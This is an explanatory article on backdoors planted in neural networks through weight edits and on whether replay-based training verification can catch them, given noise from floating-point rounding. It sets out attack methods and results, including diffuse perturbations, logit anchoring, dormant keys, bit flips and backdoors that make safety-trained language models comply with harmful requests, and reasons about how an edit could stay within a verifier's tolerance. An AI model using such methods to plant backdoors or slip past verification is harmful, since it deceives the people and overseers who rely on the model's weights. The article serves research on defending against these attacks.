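# Backdoors injected through small diffuse weight perturbations, and whether they can pass as training noise

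## What is a weight-space backdoor, and how can repeating the training expose it?

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature that an attacker chose in advance. On every other input, the network works as its users expect. A network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on the input and on a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program starts with random weights and runs the network on a small batch of examples. It measures the error, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats the process thousands of times with new batches. The developer then releases what is essentially a file of the weights, and anyone who alters them can alter the network's behaviour.

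*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a simple example of adding a backdoor to a network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the ordinary images. Whenever the pixel was lit, the backdoored network was meant to classify one digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5. Two measures describe how well such an attack works: clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Across all 90 pairs of digits, the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack success rate stayed above 99.9%.

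The same researchers then backdoored a street-sign classifier, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. A user who tests either network on held-out images measures only clean accuracy, because none of those images contains the trigger.

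### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker adds a weight-space backdoor by changing a model's weights after training. The difference between the changed weights and the original ones is the weight perturbation. Gu and colleagues instead added their backdoors through the training data, using images that carried the trigger and a false label, so the network learned the false rule along with the true ones. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, started with a trained model that had no backdoor. They searched for nearby weights that would make the model give the same answers as before on clean inputs and the attacker's answer on triggered ones.

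These two cases look quite different to someone who repeats the training. Suppose a developer publishes the weights, training data and code, and a verifier runs the code again. If the published data contain the poisoned images, an honest rerun also produces a backdoored model. The two sets of weights match, which confirms that the published model came from the stated data and code, but only inspecting the data could have revealed the backdoor. If somebody wrote the backdoor into the weights after training, the rerun won't contain it, because no step of the published training produces it. Subtracting the rerun's weights from the published weights then leaves only the perturbation.

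A backdoor counts as a weight-space backdoor if it does not follow from the *declared* training recipe. Garg and colleagues found their altered weights by further training on triggered examples, so their attack also used poisoned data. But an attacker has no reason to declare that extra stage, and a rerun of the declared recipe leaves it out.

If computers repeated a training run exactly, a verifier could rerun the training, compare the two weight files bit by bit, and detect a change to even the last digit of a single weight. In practice, honest reruns also produce different weights.

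### Why honest reruns differ

A computer stores most fractions only approximately and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in the common 32-bit format. In that order, the first two numbers cancel exactly, and the sum is the stored value of 0.2, about 0.200000003. If the computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, it rounds the sum to about 0.300000012. It then subtracts 0.1 and rounds again, to about 0.200000018. The two results differ by roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, the smallest step the format allows at this size.

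Training consists largely of long sums, each of which graphics processors (GPUs) split among thousands of threads running at once. Srivastava and colleagues trace the differences between GPU types to three causes that act together: rounding, the way chips with different numbers of computing units divide up the work, and memory delays that change which partial result arrives first. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that numerical libraries contain many routines for the same matrix product and select one based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. A single device will usually use the same routine each time, but different types of device may use different ones. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that deep learning frameworks add more variation, because some select an algorithm automatically at run time and some let threads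 add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Fixing the random seeds does not remove this variation, because seeds control only deliberate randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained a small network 1,000 times on one type of GPU, with one order-dependent operation as the only source of variation, and got 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar error. Below, "training noise" means the difference between the weights of honest runs that share data, code, settings and seeds.

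The rounding differences are tiny, but each training step starts from the weights the previous one left, so a difference at one step alters the next correction and can grow. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice under identical conditions, except that they started the second run with one weight changed by the smallest amount the number format permits. After one pass through the data the two models differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, after two passes by 2.33 and after three by 10.42. By the end of training both were about 90% accurate, but their weights differed.

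How long training stays this sensitive is less clear. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all noise from training, disturbed one of two copies of a network at a chosen moment, and continued training both. At the very start, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to separate solutions, meaning that the error rises along the straight line between their final weights. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Summers and Dinneen found nearly the full spread in accuracy even when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes. The two results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, whereas the randomness in Summers and Dinneen's experiment continued to the end. A verifier's rerun resembles Summers and Dinneen's experiment, since it has new rounding differences at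 every step. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as a simple picture of chaos would suggest.

### Repeating a run, a segment or an operation

A verifier can't expect repeated training to reproduce the claimed weights exactly, so it accepts a limited difference. The reproduction error is the measured distance between the claimed weights and those the verifier gets by repeating all or part of the training. The tolerance is the largest reproduction error that the verifier accepts as honest.

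The most direct check is to repeat the whole training run. Srivastava and colleagues describe an auditor who does this for a client who, for example, suspects that a hired trainer has added a backdoor. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. A full rerun also gives noise the most time to build up. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, found that a full rerun could end almost as far from the original as a model trained independently from different starting weights. They call the distance between two such independent models the reference distance, and an auditor who tolerated differences close to it would accept nearly any model.

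Jia and colleagues therefore repeat only segments. A segment is the training between two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers already save during training. This works because each training step depends only on the current weights, the batch of data and the settings. The verifier loads one checkpoint, runs the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Noise from before the segment doesn't affect the comparison, because the verifier starts from the same stored weights as the original run. The tolerance must be larger than the largest error from honest segments and smaller than the reference distance. As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few training updates.

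Choi and colleagues scale the error by how far the weights moved during the segment:

normalised error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the claimed checkpoint at its end, Ŵ is the verifier's own result, and the double bars denote distance. A value of 0.01 means the rerun missed the claimed endpoint by 1% of the distance travelled. Because of this scaling, the verifier can use the same threshold for segments where the weights move a lot and segments where they hardly move.

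Verifiers seldom repeat every segment. Jia and colleagues replay the largest updates in each pass through the data. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies selective replay to the fine-tuning of language models and studies how sealed records of loss and update size can guide the choice of segments. For a weight-space backdoor, the most important segment to replay is the one that ends in the released weights. If an attacker edits the finished weights, the edit falls between the last honest checkpoint and the released file, so a verifier who replays only earlier segments will miss it, however many they sample.

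An even smaller check repeats only one operation or one block of operations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system in which the trainer divides the network's layers into blocks, records the values that pass between them and commits to hashes of the records (short fingerprints that change if the data change). The verifier first confirms that the records match their hashes, then recomputes a selected block and compares the result with the record, within a tolerance for floating-point error. Little noise can accumulate over such a short calculation. In a test by Summers and Dinneen, one nondeterministic library operation varied by 0.003%. However, one block is a tiny part of a training run. The check would expose the edit only if it tied the released file to the last recorded weights and covered the update that produced those weights.

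### Measuring a weight perturbation

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the measure. The number of changed weights doesn't reflect how much each one changed, and the largest single change doesn't reflect the rest. The Euclidean size, or l2 norm, accounts for every change because it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is ordinary distance, with one dimension for each weight.

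Adding 0.001 to each of a million weights produces a perturbation with the same l2 norm as adding 1 to a single weight, because √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = √(1²) = 1.

| Perturbation | Weights changed | Largest single change | l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 added to each of a million weights | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 added to one weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A verifier who looks only at l2 distance cannot tell the million small changes from the single large one. In a model with fewer than two million weights, the million small changes would be a diffuse perturbation, meaning that most weights change by a small amount. The single large change is a sparse perturbation. Rounding differences enter through sums all over the network, so training noise should be diffuse too, and a verifier who also checked the largest single change would notice the sparse edit far sooner. Garg and colleagues limited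 the largest single change in their attack and reported it along with the l2 size and the sum of the absolute changes.

With the l2 norm, the verifier measures the length of the perturbation and noise added together, so the noise can hide an edit. In a space of millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the lengths combine roughly as in Pythagoras's theorem. If the noise has length 1 and the perturbation 0.3, the reproduction error is about √(1 + 0.09), or 1.04. The perturbation raises the error by only 4%, which is easy to miss if honest reruns vary by that much.

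### The attacker and the verifier

The attacker controls the released file. The attacker may be the trainer, as in the outsourcing case Gu and colleagues studied, or an outsider who breaks into the server hosting an honest model and replaces the weights, as Garg and colleagues imagined. The attacker also knows the check, including its distance measure and tolerance. To succeed, the attacker needs a high attack success rate, clean accuracy close to the honest model's, and a reproduction error within the tolerance.

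The verifier has a training transcript, which is Choi and colleagues' term for the data in the order it was used, the code and settings with their random seeds, and the checkpoints. The verifier does not know the trigger, so it cannot measure the attack success rate.

Published replay checks were mostly designed to catch other kinds of cheating. Jia and colleagues wanted to stop people from claiming models they hadn't trained, and Choi and colleagues wanted to catch developers who lie about their data. Choi and colleagues concede that a practical check will almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points, and they concentrate on large deviations. An honest training run followed by one slight edit to the weights deviates much less from the record. Garg and colleagues had noted that rounding errors from a change of hardware or software could hide such an edit. Srivastava and colleagues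 consider checks that allow a tolerance too easy to cheat, so they remove the noise by having the trainer record rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. Where noise remains, the attacker can learn its usual size and pattern by running honest training many times, but can't know in advance the exact rounding differences that the verifier's machines will produce.

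## How can changing every weight slightly create a backdoor?

Garg and colleagues trained the original model further on a mix of clean inputs and copies with the trigger added. The training aimed to make the new model match the original's prediction on every clean input, even where that prediction was wrong, and give the attacker's chosen label (the target label) on every triggered copy. Whenever a training step moved a weight past the limit on how far each weight could change, they set it back to the limit. They did not limit how many weights could change, so the training could alter all of them.

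They tested the method on ResNets, a common family of image classifiers named by their number of layers, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a patch of 5 × 5 pixels set to zero in the lower right corner, and the target label was "dog". They also attacked small text classifiers, including a word-CNN, a network that reads short runs of words, which sorted film reviews into positive and negative. For the reviews, the trigger was the word "trigger" at the start, and the target label was "positive". By chance, a model would give the target label to about 10% of the triggered images and 50% of the triggered reviews.

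| Model (original accuracy) | Limit per weight | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Relative l2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (91.48%) | 0.002 | 86.82% | 18.11% | 1.76% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.005 | 87.27% | 90.62% | 4.20% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 89.76% | 99.78% | 6.88% |
| ResNet-20 | none | 90.21% | 99.98% | 9.14% |
| ResNet-56 (93.27%) | 0.002 | 89.34% | 75.39% | 2.90% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 91.95% | 99.92% | 5.65% |
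| Word-CNN, film reviews (79.96%) | 0.001 | 79.60% | 52.05% | 0.07% |
| Word-CNN, film reviews | 0.005 | 72.76% | 72.08% | 0.30% |
| Word-CNN, film reviews | 0.01 | 75.77% | 92.48% | 0.54% |

The last column gives the l2 size of the perturbation as a percentage of the l2 size of the original weights. The attack on ResNet-20 mostly failed with a limit of 0.002, but it succeeded on nine in ten triggered images with a limit of 0.005. For comparison, the largest weight in that network was about 2.2, judging by the relative changes Garg and colleagues report.

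The attack also lowered clean accuracy. At the limit of 0.005, ResNet-20 lost 4.2 percentage points, which a user who knew the original accuracy could easily notice. At the tighter limit of 0.002, it lost 4.7 points even though the backdoor hardly worked. Garg and colleagues suggest that under a tight limit, training uses the small weight changes it is allowed for the backdoor, while a looser limit lets it restore the clean predictions as well. Clean accuracy did not fall on every task. On one that separates subjective from objective sentences, the word-CNN's clean accuracy rose from 88.01% to 88.49% while the attack success rate reached 100%. Garg and colleagues think this gain may come partly from the extra training examples that carry the target label.

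Their figures also show that the perturbation was diffuse in ResNet-20 but not in the word-CNN. In ResNet-20 at the limit of 0.005, the sum of the absolute changes was 5.96% of the sum of the absolute weights, while the l2 norm of the changes was 4.20% of the l2 norm of the weights. For a given l2 norm, the sum of absolute values is larger when the values are more even, so the changes were more even in size than the weights themselves. When the limit rose from 0.002 to 0.005, a factor of 2.5, the l2 norm of the changes rose by a factor of 2.4, as one would expect if most weights had moved close to the limit. In the word-CNN at the limit of 0.01, the same two percentages were 0.16% and 0.54%, so a minority of the weights accounted for most of the change.

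### Why small changes are enough

Take one triggered input, and let f be the score that the model gives to the target label. The gradient g is a list with one number per weight, which states how fast f rises as that weight rises. If the attacker changes the weights by δ₁, δ₂ and so on up to δₙ, the score changes to first order by

Δf ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Suppose every weight moves by the same small amount e, either up or down. If each weight moves in the direction that raises the score, all the terms are positive and add up to e‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ| is the l1 norm of g. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel. The change averages zero, with a typical size of e‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the l2 norm.

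ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. If every gradient entry had the same size c, the l1 norm would be 270,000c and the l2 norm √270,000 × c, or about 520c, so the aligned change would move the score about 520 times as far as the random one. With c = 0.01 and e = 0.005, for example, the aligned change raises the score by 13.5, while the random change typically moves it by 0.026. Both perturbations have an l2 size of 2.6, so a verifier who measures only l2 distance cannot distinguish them. Real gradient entries differ in size, which lowers the 520-fold ratio to about 415 if they follow a bell curve.

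In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) changed every weight of a trained network by the same amount, choosing the signs either at random or from the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a ResNet-34 with 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, random changes of 0.001 per weight altered the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, while changes of the same size aligned with the gradient cut it to 36.1%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, aligned changes of only 0.0001 lowered the accuracy from 72.5% to 62.2%. Some networks were much less sensitive, including an older type of language model that showed no noticeable decline in performance even with aligned changes of 0.001.

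Garg and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. At the limit of 0.002, the attack success rate rose from 18% for a ResNet with 20 layers to 37% with 32 and 75% with 56. Deeper ResNets have more weights to align, but they differ in other ways too, so the trend is only suggestive.

Sun and colleagues only had to damage the network, whereas a backdoor must also leave predictions on clean inputs unchanged. The perturbation therefore has to align with the gradients for triggered inputs and be nearly perpendicular to those for clean inputs. Many such directions exist in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. But the network uses many of the same weights to process a stop sign with or without a trigger sticker, so the two sets of gradients overlap, and the attacker can use only the part of the triggered-input gradients that clean inputs do not share.

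Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, express this trade-off in a formula:

δ ≈ −η H⁻¹g*

g* is the gradient of the loss on triggered examples, η is the number of triggered examples divided by the number of clean ones, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the clean loss curves in each direction. H⁻¹ makes the perturbation small in directions where the clean loss rises steeply and larger where it is nearly flat. Zhang and colleagues use a linear classifier to argue that a small perturbation is enough when the trigger is strong and occupies a feature that varies little in clean data, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word. Gu and colleagues' bright pixel in a dark corner is one such trigger.

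### Where the approximation fails

The ratio of 520 holds only for small enough changes. The first-order formula uses the gradient at the original weights, but the gradient changes as the weights move. The next term in the expansion is ½δᵀHδ, where H is now the Hessian of whichever quantity is being expanded. Doubling every weight change doubles the first-order term but quadruples the second-order term, which eventually dominates. In many networks the gradient also changes abruptly, because neurons switch on or off as their inputs cross zero.

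Sun and colleagues derived a bound on the error of the first-order estimate. When every weight may move by a fixed amount, the bound grows with that amount, the number of weights and the curvature, and shrinks as the gradient gets larger. They assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) near the weights, which may not hold for a neural network. Their measurements show the estimate breaking down. Random changes of 0.01 per weight lowered the ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 75.1%. At 0.1, random and aligned changes both reduced it to 10%, the accuracy of guessing.

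The derivation also considers only one input, while an attacker needs a single perturbation that works on thousands of triggered images. The gradients differ between images, so no perturbation can align fully with all of them. 520 is therefore a guide to how much alignment can gain, and finding how small a working backdoor can be requires experiments such as Garg and colleagues'.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a lower bound on how large a weight perturbation must be to change a classification, whatever its direction. The bound depends on the margin by which the model's current answer outscores the alternatives and on a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the outputs can change as the weights change. A tolerance below this bound would rule out a backdoor on the inputs in question, but the verifier does not know the trigger and so cannot measure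 the margins of triggered inputs.

### Could rounding errors hide the change?

Garg and colleagues claimed that rounding errors could hide a backdoor. As an example, they said that a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ would change by about 33% when converted from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format. They did not test the claim, either by comparing their perturbations with rounding errors or by rounding a backdoored model to see whether the backdoor survived.

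The example is also misleading about size. A 33% error in such a tiny weight is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, while the attack moved weights by up to 0.005, a million times as far. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.1 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding changes a weight of that size by at most 0.00003. The attack's largest change is more than 160 times that.

The argument is more plausible with 8 bits. If 256 evenly spaced values covered the whole range of ResNet-20's weights, from about −2.2 to 2.2, rounding could shift a weight by almost 0.009. But conversion tools often use a separate scale for each layer, which makes the error smaller in layers whose weights cover a narrower range.

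A verifier may still be able to detect the perturbation even where rounding errors are just as large. Rounding is usually a fixed calculation, so anyone who has the original weights and knows the conversion method can repeat the conversion and compare the results exactly. Passing off the perturbation as rounding error therefore works best against a user who has only the converted file. Attackers can also design a backdoor around the rounding step itself, which is a different kind of attack.

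### Keeping clean behaviour in place

Later work greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues penalised changes in these scores on clean inputs, a method they call logit anchoring. The new model then keeps the original's relative scores for all the classes as well as its final answers.

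The comparison used a ResNet-34 with 94.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and assumed that the attacker had only 640 images. Ordinary further training on triggered examples gave an attack success rate of 97.63% and lowered clean accuracy to 93.58%. With anchoring, the attack success rate was 97.28% and clean accuracy was 94.41%, a loss of 0.3 points. Anchoring also reduced the average squared difference between the old and new logits from 1.387 to 0.356. A user who compared the original and backdoored models image by image would therefore find smaller differences.

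Anchoring helped less when data was scarcer or the task was harder. In an experiment on film reviews with only 64 sentences available, the clean accuracy of the language model BERT fell from 93.59% to 84.85% with anchoring and to 78.91% without it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the perturbation stays small even when nothing limits its size. When they added a backdoor by training a clean model further on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the resulting model was an l2 distance of 2.109 from the clean one. When they trained a backdoored model from random starting weights, the distance was 44.10. They attribute this to the clean and backdoored models having almost the same task, which means a good backdoored solution exists close to the clean model. Further training reaches this solution long before it could reach a distant one, and then tends to stay there.

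Anchoring the model to the original's behaviour makes the weight perturbation only a little smaller. In tests with 640 images, the l2 distance was 1.510 with ordinary further training and 1.331 with anchoring. Penalising distance directly reduced it to 0.879, but the attack success rate also fell, to 93.48%. A verifier who compares weights would therefore find the anchored backdoor almost as far from the original as the ordinary one, even though the anchored backdoor is much harder to notice from the model's answers.

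One detection method feeds a finished model random noise images and looks for unusually confident answers. It easily detected the backdoor trained from random starting weights but missed the backdoors added to a clean model. Standard fine-tuning (further training on clean examples) completely removed the backdoor trained from random weights but failed to remove the anchored backdoor. A stronger method, which uses another clean model as a teacher during fine-tuning, removed almost all of the anchored backdoor.

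### Choosing the perturbation first

Garg and colleagues fitted a perturbation to an existing network. In *Dormant Neural Trojans*, Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022) instead chose a secret perturbation first and trained the network around it. The resulting model treats triggered inputs normally until the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the secret perturbation, or "key", to its weights.

One test on CIFAR-10 used a random key in the network's second layer. Without the key, the network had a clean accuracy of 78.42% and gave the target label to 9.41% of triggered images, about the rate expected by chance. With the key, clean accuracy was 77.31% and the attack success rate was 97.37%. Sparse keys also worked, and changing only five weights gave an attack success rate of 98.38%. All the experiments placed the key in a single layer, so none tested a change spread across the whole network.

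A small perturbation must point along the gradient to have a large effect, but this doesn't guarantee that a backdoor looks different from noise. An attacker who controls the training can choose the perturbation in advance, as with the random key, and shape the network so that its gradient fits. Fu and colleagues prove that for any non-zero change to one of the inner layers, some network exists in which that change activates a backdoor. The proof requires more than four hidden layers, and it doesn't show that training would find such a network or that one of a practical size would be large enough.

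Neural Cleanse and TABOR are tools that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. Over 50 training runs on handwritten digits, using sparse keys, Neural Cleanse missed 90% of the dormant backdoors and TABOR missed 86%. Both tools examined models without the key, when the trigger had no effect. A verifier who repeats the training has a better chance of detecting the backdoor, because an ordinary training recipe would not produce a network built around a secret key.

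### Diffuse changes in language models

Recent attacks on language models also alter weights directly, though mostly within a small part of the network. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate a weight change that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Their method targets the model's internal signals for refusal and compliance, because in earlier attacks that forced only an opening word such as "Sure", the model often refused a few words later.

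Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, asked an AI model to make the edits itself, given only a plain-language description of the backdoor. They ran 18 sessions on three small open models, and in 17 of them the AI settled on changes to the final layer. Some of these edits altered a single neuron, while others were dense rank-one changes. A dense rank-one change is diffuse, in that it can alter every weight in a matrix, but its rows are all multiples of a single row. A verifier could subtract the original weights and look for this pattern. There is no obvious reason why rounding differences in training would produce a change of exactly this form.

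Other successful edits were sparse. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) also asked AI models to edit weights, and one successful edit to a Qwen model changed only 0.02% of its weights. None of this work shows how small the change to each weight could be if an attacker could change every weight in a large language model. Garg and colleagues answered that question for small networks, but a comparable experiment on a modern language model appears to be missing.

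A language-model backdoor can also be detected when each weight changes only slightly. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers in fine-tuned models by analysing the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small language models, the top-ranked candidate in the entire vocabulary was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar also warns that an attacker can exploit a detection rule that selects weights by their size, and reports a failure that remains unfixed.

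Attacks on image classifiers show a similar weakness. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that attacks designed to hide in the images, or in the network's internal representations of them, could still leave identifiable traces in the weights. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) describes these traces as neurons, channels or weights that are unusually sensitive to the trigger or unusually influential later in the network. A diffuse perturbation may leave them too, since many small changes can add up to a strong response in a few neurons. It would have to avoid leaving such traces as well as stay within the tolerance.

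### Editing chosen neurons

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, took almost the opposite approach to Garg and colleagues. They edited weights directly, without retraining the network or using its training data. They selected neurons that matter little for classifying clean inputs, made them respond strongly to the trigger, and connected them to the target label. They typically used 3% to 10% of the neurons in the layers they edited this way.

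The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on each of four image tasks and lowered clean accuracy by at most about three percentage points. For example, with a checkerboard trigger, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on a network that read house numbers, and the network's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 88%.

These backdoors are also hard to find from the released weights alone. Hong and colleagues kept the edited weights within each layer's existing range, so none looked unusually large. In an appendix to the 2021 version of the paper, they compared the distribution of weights in clean and handcrafted models and found no difference that would help a defender, even one who knew what a clean model looked like. But that comparison ignores each weight's position in the network. A verifier who subtracts the original weights one by one would find large changes around a few neurons and almost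 none elsewhere.

That comparison requires a trusted copy of the original weights, which a customer who outsources training does not have. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend that the trainer supply proof that the model came from the agreed training process. They add that random variation in hardware makes this proof hard to check efficiently.

When they added enough random noise to lower clean accuracy by 5%, their handcrafted backdoors still had attack success rates of at least 98%. They state that backdoors made from small perturbations, such as Garg and colleagues', would not survive the same noise, but they report results only for their own models.

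In the first-order calculation, random noise that moves each weight as far as the backdoor did should shift the triggered score by only about 1/520 of the amount the backdoor added, assuming equal gradients. Much larger noise might erase the backdoor, but Sun and colleagues' results show that it could also damage the model's ordinary performance. Noise from honest training that is the same size as the perturbation might therefore help conceal a diffuse backdoor without disabling it.

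## How do backdoors made by bit flips or rounding differ?

A diffuse perturbation works because many tiny changes add up. A bit-flip backdoor instead flips individual bits in a few weights, changing each of those weights by a large amount. In most research on these attacks, the attacker flips the bits in the memory of a machine that is already running the model. The attacker must know the weights and where they are stored in memory, but doesn't need access to the training process or the released model file.

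### How far one flipped bit moves a weight

Before putting a model into use, developers often quantise it, which means rounding its weights to a coarser number format to save memory and time. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, attacked networks in an 8-bit format. Each layer has a step size Δ, equal to its largest absolute weight divided by 127, and every weight in the layer is a whole number of steps. Eight bits, b₇ to b₀, encode that number:

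weight = (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀) × Δ

Flipping the lowest bit, b₀, moves the weight by one step, while flipping the top bit, b₇, moves it by 128. For example, the bits 00000101 stand for 5 steps, and flipping the top bit gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123 steps. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.5, a step is about 0.0039 and the flip moves the weight by about 0.504. Garg and colleagues' diffuse attack on ResNet-20 worked with changes limited to 0.005 per weight, about a hundredth of the change from that flip.

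The 8-bit format limits how much an attacker can change a weight with one bit flip. In a floating-point format, a flip in the exponent can multiply a weight by an enormous factor. Rakin and colleagues chose 8-bit networks because earlier work had found them harder to attack.

### Attacks that need only a few flips

TBT stands for Targeted Bit Trojan, "trojan" being another word for backdoor. Rakin and colleagues identified the neurons feeding the final layer that most affect the target class, designed a trigger that strongly activates those neurons, and then calculated which bits of the final layer's weights to flip. Because the trigger is fitted to the network, the weight changes don't have to produce the backdoor's whole effect, as they did for Garg and colleagues, who fixed their trigger in advance.

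The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Changing one weight by δ therefore changes the score by δ times that neuron's output, so the first-order formula for diffuse changes is exact here. If the trigger drives a neuron's output to 8 and a bit flip raises its weight by 0.5, the target score rises by 4. The same flip barely changes the score on a clean image that leaves the neuron's output near zero.

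The network was a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, or 88 million weight bits. After 84 bit flips, it classified 92% of CIFAR-10 test images carrying the trigger as the target class. The trigger covered almost a tenth of the image. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.28%, a loss that ordinary testing would expose. Keeping it at about 89% took 413 flips. The attack success rate also depended on the target class, ranging from 80.82% to 99.20% when Rakin and colleagues tried all ten classes with a budget of 150 weights.

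*ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) cut the number of flips to 12 by searching every layer instead of only the last. It scores each weight by multiplying its gradient by how far the weight can rise without leaving the layer's existing range. It then changes the most promising weight, measures the result and repeats.

In *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022) made the trigger less visible by slightly changing the image's pixel values and shifting its pixels small distances, rather than pasting a square on it. Fifteen people rated the altered images from 1 (obvious) to 5 (hard to notice). The average was 4.0, compared with 1.0 for images with TBT's square.

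The table compares the three attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with the same target class. The ProFlip figures are the ones Bai and colleagues quote.

| Attack | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, 24 weights changed | 84 | 91.9% | 82.28% | 91.93% |
| TBT, 97 weights changed | 413 | 91.9% | 89.09% | 93.23% |
| ProFlip | 12 | 93.1% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
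| Hardly perceptible trojan | 10 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 98.7% |

The last row overstates the effect of the weight change. In a separate test with a different target class, Bai and colleagues optimised only the trigger and flipped no bits. The trigger sent 90.9% of the CIFAR-10 images to the target class, compared with 94.1% when they optimised it together with 12 flips. On CIFAR-10, the attack mostly exploited a weakness that the unmodified network already had, which comparing weights cannot reveal. The flips mattered more on ImageNet, where ten of them raised the attack success rate from 70.5% to 95.2%.

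Other attacks use no trigger. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) made a network misclassify one chosen, unaltered image. Its method, TA-LBF, treats each bit as a 0-or-1 variable and looks for a solution with few flips. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it succeeded every time with 7.37 flips on average and lowered accuracy on other images by 0.09%. This is not strictly a backdoor, because the attacker cannot activate it with new inputs, but it poses the same problem for a verifier because test images are unlikely to include the chosen one.

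Each bit flip in a running machine takes time and raises the risk of discovery, so these attackers make few flips and accept a large change from each. An attacker who edits the weight file before release can change a million weights as easily as ten, and has no reason to prefer a sparse perturbation unless the verifier's check is worse at detecting one.

### Which measure would reveal 84 flips?

TBT's 84 flips fell on only 24 weights. As a simpler case, suppose each had hit the top bit of a different weight. Every affected weight would then move by 128 steps, and the l2 size of the perturbation would be

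√84 × 128 ≈ 1,173 steps

Now spread the same l2 size evenly over all 11 million weights, treating the step as equal in every layer. Each weight would move by

1,173 / √11,000,000 ≈ 0.35 step

A verifier whose l2 tolerance allows an average change of that size would also accept the 84 flips. The largest single change is 128 steps for the flips and 0.35 in the other case, so a verifier who also measured the largest change would notice the flips immediately. The conclusion also holds for the actual attack. An 8-bit weight can move by at most 255 steps, so changes to 24 weights have an l2 size of at most √24 × 255, or about 1,249 steps.

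Whether the l2 measure misses the flips depends on how else the two sets of weights differ. Suppose the verifier compares the 8-bit file with full-precision weights from a rerun. Even if the rerun reproduced the training perfectly, rounding to the nearest step would leave errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 step. Over 11 million weights, the l2 size of these errors is √(11,000,000 / 12), or about 957 steps. The 84 top-bit flips would raise the total to about 1,514, which a verifier who had calculated the expected rounding error should notice. Twelve such flips, ProFlip's number, would raise it only to about 1,055, a 10% increase that training noise could easily hide.

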